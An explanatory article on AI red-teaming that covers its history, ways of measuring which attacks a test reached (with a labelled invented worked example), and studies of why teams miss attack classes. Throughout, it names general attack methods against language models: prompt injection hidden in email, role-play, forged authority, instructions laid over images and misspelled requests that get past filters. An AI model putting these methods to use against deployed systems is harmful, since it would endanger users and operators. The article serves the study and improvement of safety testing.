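# Red-teaming coverage: why organisations test AI systems against different attacks, and how to map what was tested

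## What red-teaming is and what it means to cover the possible attacks

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose, by hand or with software, to find its failures before other people do. The target may be a bare language model (a program that reads text and writes replies) or a whole product built around one, such as an assistant that reads a user's email. A red team tries to make the target leak private data, help with a crime or obey a stranger's hidden instructions, then reports what worked to the people who can fix it. Developers often present the results as evidence that a system is safe to release. The strength of that evidence depends on which attacks the team tried. The share of possible attacks that a test reaches, under some way of counting them, is usually called its coverage.

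### From war games to language models

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in the simulations it ran for the US government during the Cold War, with a red team playing the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began to send red teams against classified computer systems, and in the 1990s specialists known as "tiger teams" did similar work for hire. The idea of mapping vulnerabilities also comes from computer security. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, cite a definition from that field under which a red team models an adversary and maps the space of vulnerabilities, whereas penetration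 testers simply try to find holes in a given system.

Interest in red-teaming AI is older than today's chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI misuse, suggested red-team exercises for adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs crafted to fool a model. Microsoft formally set up its AI Red Team that year. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team at first looked for conventional security flaws and ways to evade older machine-learning models.

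Language models became the main target of red-teaming after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. A US presidential order of 2023 then wrote red-team safety tests into federal policy. The government has since rescinded that order, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) records, but the practice has spread without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers' own safety frameworks commonly call for an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, often with red-teaming as part of the evidence. In April 2025, ISO/IEC, the joint programme of two international standards bodies, listed a project for a technical specification on red-teaming AI systems.

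Despite this official attention, "red-teaming" still has no settled meaning. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues compared six published exercises on systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for judging the result. They found three kinds of team: handpicked experts, crowds recruited online or at live events, and language models that the organisers had prompted or trained to attack.

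The three work at very different scales. Microsoft's in-house experts had run over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. A public exercise that autumn, open to any adult living in the United States, enrolled 457 people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants tried, among other things, to get harmful food advice out of a meal-planning system. In research, most red-teaming is now automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated.

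### How one exercise runs

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator, divides a red-teaming exercise into four stages: setting up the team and its objectives, writing and entering attacks, analysing the outputs, and acting on the findings. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has fifteen steps. In the first five, before anyone designs an attack, the organisation decides to launch the exercise, finds money and people, settles the scope, prepares a test environment and agrees whom to call if something goes wrong.

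The team then works out what could go wrong and how an attacker might cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the damage and reasoning backwards, because a team that starts from its favourite tricks is less likely to find anything that matters in practice. In one of their examples, a scammer targets an assistant that summarises a user's email. The scammer's goal is to get the user to click on a malicious link. The way in is an ordinary email, and the method is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that the model reads so that it follows them against the wishes of its operator or user. An attacker, a goal, a way in and a method together make a scenario, which is the unit that a red team plans and runs.

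A red-teaming exercise takes many attempts. In the Japanese guide, the team first tries individual prompts, then attacks the complete system, keeping records throughout. A judge decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a second language model, or a program that checks, for example, whether the assistant actually sent the email. The share of attempts judged successful is the attack success rate. Ofcom warns that both human reviewers and automated classifiers make mistakes, so any figure based on counting successes contains some error. The attempts are followed by a report, an improvement plan, and a later check on whether the improvements worked. In Ofcom's example, a social media platform discovers that misspelled requests get past its chatbot's filters and updates the list of prohibited prompts.

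A benchmark gives every model the same fixed prompts, which makes scores easy to compare. Red teams instead adapt their attacks to the target and change them as results come in. This lets them find failures that no fixed list covers, but it also means an outsider cannot tell from the words "we red-teamed it" which attacks the team tried.

### Why nobody can try every attack

A language model accepts any text, so no team can test every possible input. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attack 30 tokens long (a sentence or two) can take 50,000^30 forms, or about 10^141. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^30 attacks would remain, and a team that tried a million every second would need about 30 million billion years. Longer attacks, conversations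 of several turns, images and documents add to the total. Each attack also needs more than one try, because models choose their words partly at random and may refuse once and comply the next time. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws five replies to each attack and counts the attack as successful only if all five are unsafe.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the model as a function from the set P of all prompts to the set of all responses. The red team picks a subset A of P, with at most N_max prompts, to expose as much risk as possible. The prompts in A must also be diverse and, together, produce failures in each of six threat categories. Without the category requirement, a search could use all its prompts on the category where the model fails most easily.

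A team can cover six categories, though not all of P, and every usable measure of coverage groups individual attacks in some such way. Security specialists have long listed kinds of weakness separately from individual cases. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) recommend doing the same for AI weaknesses that no patch removes, recording the weakness as a class and each particular way of exploiting it as an instance.

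A few dozen attempts can be informative about a whole group of attacks if the attacks in it work for similar reasons. *AutoPI*, an automated red-teaming system for prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), relies on the conjecture that working injections lie in dense regions, one for each technique, separated by gaps that small edits rarely cross. Damianakis and Psounis call this an intuition behind their design, not a proven property. If it is false, a group in which forty attempts failed might still contain an attack that works. Feffer and colleagues (2026) call risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery" because somebody has to choose the groups.

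### The axes of a coverage map

An attack can be grouped in several ways at once. Its harm category is the kind of bad outcome it aims for, such as a privacy leak, and its attack class is the method it uses. *CART* (2026), which describes an automated testing system, also separates the risk category (what can go wrong) from the strategy (how to test for it). Harm category and attack class vary independently. For example, role-play can draw out dangerous instructions or someone's home address, and a team seeking the address can also use flattery or a forged message from the administrator.

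The third axis is the attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker can reach the target, such as the chat box, a retrieved web page or the output of a tool. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether a model that accepts images and text would help with illegal activities. It usually refused requests sent as text but often complied when the team laid the instructions over a picture. Testing the same model for the same harm through text alone would have made it seem safer than it was.

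The fourth axis is the type of attacker. Microsoft's team plays both scammers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Attackers also differ in access. Some can inspect a model's internal workings, while others can only send inputs and see the outputs.

A coverage map is a table with a cell for each combination of, for example, harm category, attack class and attack surface. Each cell records whether anyone tested that combination, how hard, and with what result. Combining the axes matters because a test can cover everything on each axis and still miss many combinations. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), on automated attacks against software agents, uses 9 risk categories and 12 attack strategies, which make 108 combinations. Its first 500 successful attacks included every category and every strategy. However, they reached just over 95 combinations for one of the paper's two types of attack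 and just over 65 for the other, which left about 40% of the combinations unreached for the second type.

A team may reasonably remove some blank cells from the map. For example, a small model that cannot decode scrambled text cannot follow instructions hidden in it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues regard such tests as a likely waste of resources. The team should report which cells it removed, because removing untested cells raises the percentage covered. The choice of rows and columns is also open to dispute, and published taxonomies, which are ordered lists of classes with rules for what belongs in each, define the classes differently.

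### Four meanings of coverage

Attempted coverage is the share of cells, or of classes on a single axis, in which the team tried at least one attack. It describes only the test, so it does not change when the target improves. It also doesn't account for effort, since one clumsy attempt counts the same as a thousand good ones in the same cell. Attempted coverage is harder to measure when software writes the attacks. AutoPI asks a language model for an injection built on each of 132 sub-techniques in turn, but Damianakis and Psounis note that the model may return text that uses a different technique from the one requested. A log of requests would then overstate what was tried, so they label the finished texts instead.

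Success coverage is the share of cells or classes in which at least one attack succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis define their measure this way, over classes, techniques and sub-techniques. Hu and colleagues apply a stricter test to 14 safety policies, counting a policy as covered only if more than 10% of the attacks aimed at it succeed. Because only successful attacks count, clumsy attempts add little to this measure. But a cell where the team worked hard and every attack failed scores the same as a cell that nobody tested.

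Success coverage therefore falls when the target is stronger, even if the test has not changed. Hu and colleagues ran the same attack prompts against several models. The prompts covered 64.3% of the policies on two Llama 3.1 models and 78.6% on models from the Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, because the Llama models refused more. Against a perfectly robust target, every red team would have a success coverage of zero. So Hu and colleagues read a high value as a sign of either a better method or a less safe target, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

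AutoPI's results show the same effect on a larger scale. Its successful attacks covered 31 of 34 techniques against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and 9 of 34 against Claude Haiku 5.5, which resisted far better. Some of the drop comes from the smaller sample and stricter labelling in the second test, which used 97 scenarios instead of 949 and counted a technique only when all three annotators had marked it.

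The third meaning does without categories and measures how far the attacks lie from one another. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For n attacks with embeddings x₁ to xₙ, a common measure of spread is the average distance over all pairs:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

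The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, so a team that rewrites one attack a hundred times gets a D close to zero. Hu and colleagues take a related approach, clustering the embeddings and counting the distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts.

Spread needs no agreed list of classes, and it can pick up variety that a list's makers never thought of. But it doesn't show what share of the possible attacks was tested. A large D means that the attacks differ from each other, but it doesn't show which regions they all missed. Two attacks on unrelated topics may also be far apart and still use the same trick. Damianakis and Psounis mask the attacker's goal before measuring, to exclude differences of topic, but the ranking still depended partly on the encoder, the software that made the embeddings. Over all scenarios, a rival attacker matched AutoPI under one encoder and beat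 it under another. They also cite findings that surface edits can inflate such distances, which is a serious weakness if anyone is rewarded for a high score.

Spread and success coverage can move in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues trained an attacking model on two sets of examples, one of which had near-duplicates removed. Training on that set raised the number of topics from about 182 to 346, while policy coverage fell from 92.9% to 85.9%.

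People usually want the last meaning, the share of all the target's failures that the team has already found. If the target has F distinct failures and the team has found f of them, coverage is f/F. Finding 60 failures would be reassuring if F were 65 but alarming if it were 6,000. F is unknown, though statistical methods can estimate it from how often new finds repeat old ones. This measure gives trivial and catastrophic failures equal weight, and one team's finds provide little basis for estimating how many failures its methods could never produce.

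### A worked example with 24 cells

In this example, which uses invented figures, two teams test the email assistant. They agree on three harm categories (a privacy leak, a fraudulent message sent in the user's name, and dangerous advice), four attack classes (persuasion, role-play, disguised text and forged authority) and two surfaces (the chat box and incoming email). That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 cells. Each team has a budget of 240 attempts. Each entry shows successes out of attempts, with a dash where a team tried nothing.

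| Attack class and surface | Privacy leak | Fraudulent message | Dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, chat | A 15/40, B 1/12 | A 15/40, B 2/12 | A 15/40, B 0/12 |
| Role-play, chat | A 15/40, B 1/12 | A 0/40, B 0/12 | A 0/40, B 1/12 |
| Disguised text, chat | A –, B 0/12 | A –, B 1/12 | A –, B 1/12 |
| Forged authority, chat | A –, B 1/12 | A –, B 0/12 | A –, B 0/12 |
| Persuasion, email | A –, B 1/12 | A –, B 2/12 | A –, B 0/12 |
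| Role-play, email | A –, B – | A –, B – | A –, B – |
| Disguised text, email | A –, B 0/12 | A –, B 0/12 | A –, B – |
| Forged authority, email | A –, B 6/12 | A –, B 5/12 | A –, B 2/12 |

Team A put all its attempts into 6 cells and succeeded 60 times, in 4 of those cells. Team B spread its attempts over 20 cells and succeeded 24 times, in 12 of those cells.

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
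| Attack success rate | 60/240 = 25% | 24/240 = 10% |
| Attempted coverage of cells | 6/24 = 25% | 20/24 = 83% |
| Success coverage of cells | 4/24 = 17% | 12/24 = 50% |
| Attempted coverage of harm categories alone | 3/3 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Attempted coverage of attack classes alone | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |

A had a much higher attack success rate than B. It was also more skilful where the two teams overlapped, succeeding in 45 of 120 attempts at persuasion through the chat box, against B's 3 of 36. But A never sent the assistant an email, so its report would not mention B's most successful attack, forged authority through email, which worked in 13 of 36 attempts. If both teams had reported only by harm category, as is easy to do when a company organises its safety policies that way, each could have truthfully claimed to have covered everything.

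Suppose the developer fixes most of what B found, and B repeats the same 240 attempts. If attacks now succeed in only 3 cells, success coverage drops from 50% to 12.5% while attempted coverage stays at 83%. The drop reflects the developer's fixes and doesn't mean that B tested less carefully.

In real measurements too, the method with the higher success rate can find a narrower range of attacks. In the tests that Damianakis and Psounis ran on Qwen3.6-35B, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke 84.1% of the scenarios, and its successes used 21 of the 34 techniques. AutoPI's broad sweep broke 42.9% and used 31. The trained attacker's technique count comes from a longer run than its success rate, which if anything raises the count. They also cite ASPIRE, another automated system, where a search that only refined what already worked had a 45.5% success rate and found 24 distinct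 vulnerabilities, while a search that only explored had a 40.0% success rate and found 81.

### Why an omitted class matters

An attacker needs only one method that works. Sinha and colleagues state that attackers go for the weakest link, whether it is in the AI model or in the ordinary software around it. A system is therefore only as robust as it is against the class of attack it handles worst, and an average over classes can hide that weakness.

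Damianakis and Psounis turn the point into an inequality. Let C be the set of all attack classes and S the set that a team actually tested. For each class c, let R(c) be the target's survival rate against an attacker who does the best possible job using only that class. The test can then find the lowest R(c) in S, while the target's real robustness is the lowest in C, and

min R(c) over c in S ≥ min R(c) over c in C.

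The inequality holds because every class in S is also in C, and adding entries to a list can lower its minimum but never raise it. The two sides are equal only if S includes a weakest class. Leaving classes out can therefore make a system look safer than it is, but never less safe.

Suppose the email assistant's true survival rates are 60% for persuasion, 80% for role-play, 75% for disguised text and 35% for forged authority. Team A tested only the first two, so even with unlimited time and talent it would have reported 60%, when the right answer is 35%. Team B avoided this error by testing all four. But the inequality assumes a best-effort attacker within each class, and twelve attempts per cell fall well short of that, so Team B's measured survival rates will probably be too high in every class.

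A team can greatly underestimate how well a class of attack works, even if it didn't deliberately exclude that class from testing. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which an adaptive attacker failed to break Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use a single technique, imitating the formatting of the conversation itself, it failed in only 36%. The general search had evidently not used that technique to its full effect.

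Attacks that a red team misses are also left out of repairs, because developers train the next model on the attacks that worked. In one case that Damianakis and Psounis report, a developer added new injections to its training data, and these clustered on two templates. The model learned to resist the attacks that the red team supplied, but the success rate of a family of attacks outside the training set rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

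Like S, the set C may be incomplete, because it contains only the attack classes that somebody has described so far. If there are others, a team that tests every class in C is still testing only a subset, and its minimum may again be too high.

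## Why people and organisations think of different attacks

The attack classes a red team tests depend first on which ones its members think of. When people write attacks by hand, nobody tries role-play until it occurs to someone. Studies of red teams at work suggest that a lack of imagination explains only some of the gaps in manual red-teaming. People do overlook whole kinds of attack, but they also skip attacks they could have thought of, or abandon ones that were working, because of how they are paid or managed.

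### Anthropic's crowd exercise of 2022

The fullest record of the attacks individuals try when left to themselves comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paid 324 people in the United States to attack its early language models. It recruited 307 mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. Together they made 38,961 attacks. The models came in three sizes and four types, which ranged from one with almost no safety measures to one trained on human feedback to be harmless. All were much weaker than current models, so their failure rates don't show how often today's systems would fail.

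The instructions left the choice of attack almost entirely to the workers. Their task was to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation, with a short list of example topics and encouragement to be creative. The instructions did not define "harmful". Before each attack, workers wrote a short description of their plan, then talked to the model, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the model produced two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Afterwards, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Each job consisted of five conversations, and workers could do more than one job.

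About 50 of the 324 workers made about 80% of the attacks. If the attacks had been divided equally within each group, each of the 50 would have made about 620 and each of the other 274 about 28. Two attacks picked at random would then come from the same person 1.3% of the time, as often as in a crowd of 77 equally active people. Activity also varied within each group, so the equivalent crowd was smaller still. Ganguli and colleagues checked that the most prolific and the most skilful workers had not distorted their comparison of the models, but that check did not measure how varied the attacks were.

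Reviewers tagged a random sample of 1,000 attack conversations by topic, giving each up to two of 20 tags. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism came up less often. In the full collection, the researchers found a cluster of 916 attempts to extract personal information, just over 2% of the total.

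Pay partly explains which attacks people try. Workers on Mechanical Turk received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they earned more per hour by finishing quickly. Some wrote one request for an insult with two blanks in it, then submitted it repeatedly with different words filled in. They may well have had better ideas, but they had little financial reason to use them.

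Other gaps are harder to explain by pay. The models were trained partly on computer code, yet the researchers saw no attack that asked for a malicious program. When Anthropic's own staff attacked the models informally, they found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. One was role-play, in which the attacker asks the model to speak as a malevolent character.

A group this large should seldom miss an idea that is even slightly common. If each of the 324 workers independently had a one in a hundred chance of trying an attack that involved code, the probability that none of them would try one is 0.99^324, or about 4%. If the chance was one in a thousand, that probability is 72%. The idea was therefore probably much rarer than one in a hundred among these people under these instructions, and hiring more people like them would have been a slow way to find it. At one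 in a thousand, another hundred workers would have had about a 10% chance of producing at least one example. Mentioning code in the instructions would have required no extra workers. The researchers considered this but preferred to be less prescriptive to encourage creativity, and they write that the right balance is unclear.

The crowd's makeup may have affected which attacks it missed, but the exercise provides no direct evidence of this. Anthropic surveyed the workers anonymously and could not match their backgrounds to the attacks they made. Of the 115 workers who answered the survey, 60 were women and 54 were men, 94 were white, and 106 reported no disability. About two thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a more structured kind of red-teaming, cites the exercise among those whose members were mostly white, heterosexual and without disabilities.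 It adds that men often outnumbered women in these exercises, though they did not in this survey.

Professional knowledge may also affect which attacks people think of. Ganguli and colleagues compare their crowd with the red team for the image generator DALL·E 2, which was made up of experts chosen for their fields. That team's categories included copyright and trademarks, which were neither uncovered nor considered in the crowd exercise. However, the difference may come as much from the systems tested as from the experts, because an image generator can reproduce a logo and a chatbot mostly can't.

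### What people have learned to look for

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked more directly how people's training affects the work. They interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets (collections of attack prompts for testing models). All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students.

Twenty of the 22 saw red-teaming as a search problem: there are too many possible prompts to try them all, and a good method finds many varied successes efficiently. The other two saw it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or a chatbot that contradicts itself, and measured their results against labels fixed in advance. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the search view to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, and the detection view to natural language processing, the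 older study of how computers handle text. These views match people's fields only loosely, since only four of the 22 named machine learning or reinforcement learning as their field, and several who took the search view worked on natural language processing.

Still, people who held the two views tended to study different attacks. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single messages, in which the attacker sends one prompt and reads one reply. Three studied attacks that unfold over a conversation, including both people who held the detection view, whose subjects were dialogue and hate speech. An organisation that recruited its whole team from the majority would probably test few conversations, however inventive its members were at writing single prompts. The study may understate the variety, because the interviewers left out people who work on images, code or security exploits.

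### What employers ask for and what they stop

An employee's ideas for attacks also have to fit the job. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work. Ten worked at technology companies, two of them as outside contractors, and most of the others were at universities.

People understood red-teaming differently depending on where they worked. The two contractors described it as imitating hackers to find flaws in networks and systems. An employee of a technology company said it meant testing how both the system and its users react. A risk specialist who had helped test a government chatbot compared it to content moderation done in advance. Asked to red-team the same chatbot, the contractors would probably start with the servers behind it, while the risk specialist would start with what it says about sensitive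 subjects.

Some employers set much narrower limits. One interviewee worked for a social media platform where an AI system writes comments under users' posts. Each of the four team members watched for a different set of keywords, and they discussed only those keywords when they met. The risk specialist had received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion online. The task was to write prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms. The specialist could be inventive with the prompts but could not choose which harms to test for, so a reply that gave dangerous medical advice in ordinary words would not have counted as a finding.

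In another case, managers told a team to stop after its attack had succeeded. One contractor's team was testing a weather-forecasting system. It got into the underlying software, paused the sensors that supplied data, and generated false reports of disasters. Managers first thought the reports might be useful for publicity, but later ordered the team to halt the attacks because, in the contractor's words, "They want the blue team to win." The blue team, which defends the system, had no way to repair the flaw. The other contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Both contractors mentioned false weather alerts, so they may have been describing the same project.

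Ren and colleagues attribute this resistance largely to timing. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. At that stage a serious finding means expensive rework and a delayed launch. Red teams also tend to have little standing inside the organisation. In one government project six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns.

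Close contact with the developers can narrow a test without anyone ordering it. One researcher said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along those lines, which is where the defences are. The risk specialist's manager instead told the team, "Use your imaginations", because he or she assumed engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. Defenders do often prepare for the categories on a published list, but the assumption was unsafe. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey of red-teaming found that the vulnerabilities researchers had published, and in some cases reported to developers, had mostly persisted. A team that avoids known attacks to be original may therefore miss the ones most likely to work.

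Few interviewees used research on the product's users. When the interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, one said people who easily believe others, another said teenagers, and a third said only the customers of the company's shopping platform. But one contractor's company recruited aggressive users to test alongside the professional testers, and the same contractor had learned from a user survey that older people who receive a false alert may never trust the technology again. Without such information, a team has to guess who might be harmed and how, and has little basis for deciding which attacks it can safely leave out.

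Seventeen interviews are enough to establish that these things happen and how they come about, but not how common they are. Two of the 17 interviewees said that superiors wanted the defenders to win. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 1.5% and 36%, and this sample was not random, because early interviewees helped to recruit later ones. Some of the study's counts cover only 15 people, because the researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience. The long lists of banned terms reflect Chinese regulation and may have no close counterpart elsewhere, although pressure before a launch is not unique to China. The interviews record the managers' motives only as their subordinates understood them.

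### Time, access and separate professions

In published exercises from other countries, resources differ as much as instructions do. Instructions alone vary along thirteen dimensions, according to a 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues. In the six exercises compared in the 2024 survey, members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and those recruited at a live event could complete only one. They could only send the model prompts and read its replies. By contrast, red-teaming reportedly lasted six or seven months before release in two exercises. Some experts also received versions of the model without its safety guardrails. When organisers used language models to carry out the attacks, they usually needed full access to the target's internal parameters. They identified successful attacks with classifiers trained on existing collections of offensive text, which cover only some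 kinds of offence.

These conditions affected what the teams tested. According to Feffer and colleagues, crowds concentrated on risks where they could succeed quickly, so risks that take longer to attack may have gone entirely untested. Experts had different priorities and explored them in more depth. A 50-minute session also rules out any attack that takes a week to develop, whoever takes part.

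The comparison has two weaknesses. One of the six exercises is Anthropic's crowd exercise, so the survey partly reuses the same evidence. The kind of team, the time and the access also changed together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. An exercise that gave a crowd open-ended instructions and plenty of time would help, but Feffer and colleagues found none.

Researchers favour some risks over others. The same survey sorted 104 research papers by the risks they studied. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that nearly everyone would call a failure, such as leaking private data. Fourteen covered both, and two started from neither. A company that chooses its attacks by reading the research will find far more on offensive text than on leaks.

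The gap between security specialists and AI specialists is wider still. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about conventional security red teams and 99 about AI red teams. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none of the security papers did. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system for weak points or exploiting flaws in its ordinary software. Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, because teams don't publish everything they do. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which began partly by looking for conventional security flaws, doesn't fit the pattern. But if the division is nearly as sharp in practice, an email assistant could pass both kinds of test without anyone checking whether a hidden instruction could make it misuse a badly protected database.

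Sinha and colleagues want the two professions to merge. They also present the opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that the habits of security testing would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Some opponents want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. Sinha and colleagues reply, in part, that components which are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined. Such failures may go untested because nobody is responsible for them. But security teams have traditionally worried about harm to organisations, so a merged team that worked entirely as they do might pay little attention to a chatbot's effect on a distressed user. Planning an exercise together would let the two professions combine their knowledge without merging.

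### Do more people widen coverage?

One remedy is to invite outsiders to do the testing. Kennedy and colleagues describe three public exercises held in 2024. They argue that companies' own teams are not varied enough, know too much about the systems they test, and sort harms into the developer's categories when users might choose others. A large and varied public team should reduce all three problems.

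The first was the exercise with 457 participants, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Enrolment was open and participants chose their own methods, but the organisers decided which harms to look for. Participants attacked three language models in three scenarios. One was the meal planner. In the other two, they tried to get errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide.

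The second exercise took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. The organisers drew the team from the 30 best scorers in the first exercise and split it in two. Four companies or other owners supplied the targets, including a text-to-video system. This time the testers worked through six risk categories from an official list and also had to judge how useful the list was. Choosing top scorers selects for skill but also favours people whose methods suited the earlier scenarios.

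The third, organised with Singapore's media and technology regulator, tested for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages. The team's variety was clearly relevant to this harm, because a speaker of a language can recognise an insult or stereotype that an English-speaking team would neither think to provoke nor notice in the reply.

There is little evidence that this careful design worked. Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises produce meaningful results, but their paper gives no count of the failures found and no comparison with a company's own team. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that about 40 researchers in the CAMLIS exercise found 139 new ways around safeguards in two days. The official report was never published, reportedly for political reasons. A participant in what appears to be the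 same exercise also wrote in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the team's report had not been published.

Finding 139 ways around safeguards in two days doesn't by itself show wider coverage. The 139 might belong to a hundred attack classes or to five, and the developers might already have known about many of them. A better test would give insiders and outsiders the same system for the same number of hours, then count the classes that only one group found. Neither account of the exercise mentions such a comparison.

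NIST sees a more specific benefit in large public competitions: they reveal what dedicated attackers can do against models that already resist the known, fixed attacks. It still lists covering the enormous range of possible attacks in ordinary language as an unsolved problem in security testing. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report based on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events, questions who gets to define a model's bad behaviour, and whether these events protect the public or merely use it as a resource. The meal planner, travel adviser and film guide show how that definition affects coverage. Several hundred people may have several hundred ideas about what could go wrong, but an exercise with three set goals uses very few of them.

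Companies have also begun to seek outside expertise. In Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026), of the company's AI Red Team, announced an External Red Team Alliance, arguing that many of the most serious failures require knowledge of a specialist field, language or region that no single internal team can fully supply. This is a notable admission from a company with a large and experienced team of its own, even in a promotional announcement.

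Through the alliance, Microsoft has made gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join red-teaming operations directly. Pistorius (2026) reports a $25,000 gift to the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its own group. If every laboratory received that much, the gifts would total $450,000. They come without conditions, so the laboratories need not attack any Microsoft product. The gifts may eventually lead to new methods, but the specialist network is more likely to fill particular gaps in a test. The July 2026 announcement contained no results from either the gifts or the network.

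Outsiders also differ from insiders in what they can do with a finding. Feffer and colleagues observe that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, while an external team is freer to recommend it but often cannot enforce it. An outside team might have reported the flaw in the weather system more openly than the contractors could, but it would still have needed someone inside the organisation to act on the report.

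### The case for imagination

Red teams should do more than work through a list of attacks, because somebody had to think of each one before it could be listed. Role-play is now a familiar attack class, but in 2022 Anthropic's staff came across it while trying things out, after 324 paid attackers had produced no example of it that the researchers could point to.

Even carefully made lists leave things out. Ganguli and colleagues based their 20 topic tags on published taxonomies of harm, companies' content moderation rules, and the 100 most harmful conversations in their own data, yet reviewers still often used the tag "Other". The tags describe subjects rather than methods, but a list of methods would not obviously be easier to complete.

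The 2024 survey supports this. In all six exercises, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But Feffer and colleagues found those exercises through public reports and news stories, and an exercise that discovered nothing would have been less likely to make the news. The survey therefore shows that open-ended attacks can add to systematic tests, but not how often they do.

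Experts can think of attacks that depend on knowing a field, and they can tell whether an attack has worked. Some workers in the Anthropic exercise asked the model for instructions on making weapons or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues could not be sure that those workers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. Even on ordinary topics, people disagreed about whether an attack had worked. When the attackers and three reviewers gave yes-or-no verdicts on the same conversations, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

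Software can produce many variations on a good idea once somebody has had it. One of the contractors in China needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model but could find very little, so they had ChatGPT rewrite each good example in many versions. The rest of the team soon adopted the method. Of the 15 interviewees whom Ren and colleagues counted, 11 had high hopes for tools built specifically for automated red-teaming but didn't rely on the ones available. One university researcher thought that experts from each field would still have to supply the first examples and principles, because a tool has nothing to build on in an unexplored field.

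Ganguli and colleagues suggest using a taxonomy to direct part of the work and open-ended attacks to find what the taxonomy lacks. In their own exercise, a taxonomy with an entry for computer code would have prompted attacks that nobody in the crowd appears to have tried. The staff discovered role-play attacks because they were free to try whatever they liked.

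## How the wording of the instructions changes what is found

Anthropic's paid attackers might have asked its models for malicious code if the instructions had mentioned code, but Ganguli and colleagues used only one version of the instructions. Feffer and colleagues compared different red-teaming instructions in a 2026 study, using language models in place of a crowd. They expected a framing effect, in which people respond differently to the same problem when its wording changes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in 1981 in experiments on decisions. Language models are known to be sensitive to wording, so the open questions were how much the instructions matter and which of their features make the difference.

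### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

The study began with a review of 228 exercises and methods. People wrote the attacks in 38 of them. The researchers left out fixed jailbreak texts and attacks computed from a model's internal workings, because neither comes with instructions to analyse. They found that the rest differed along thirteen dimensions.

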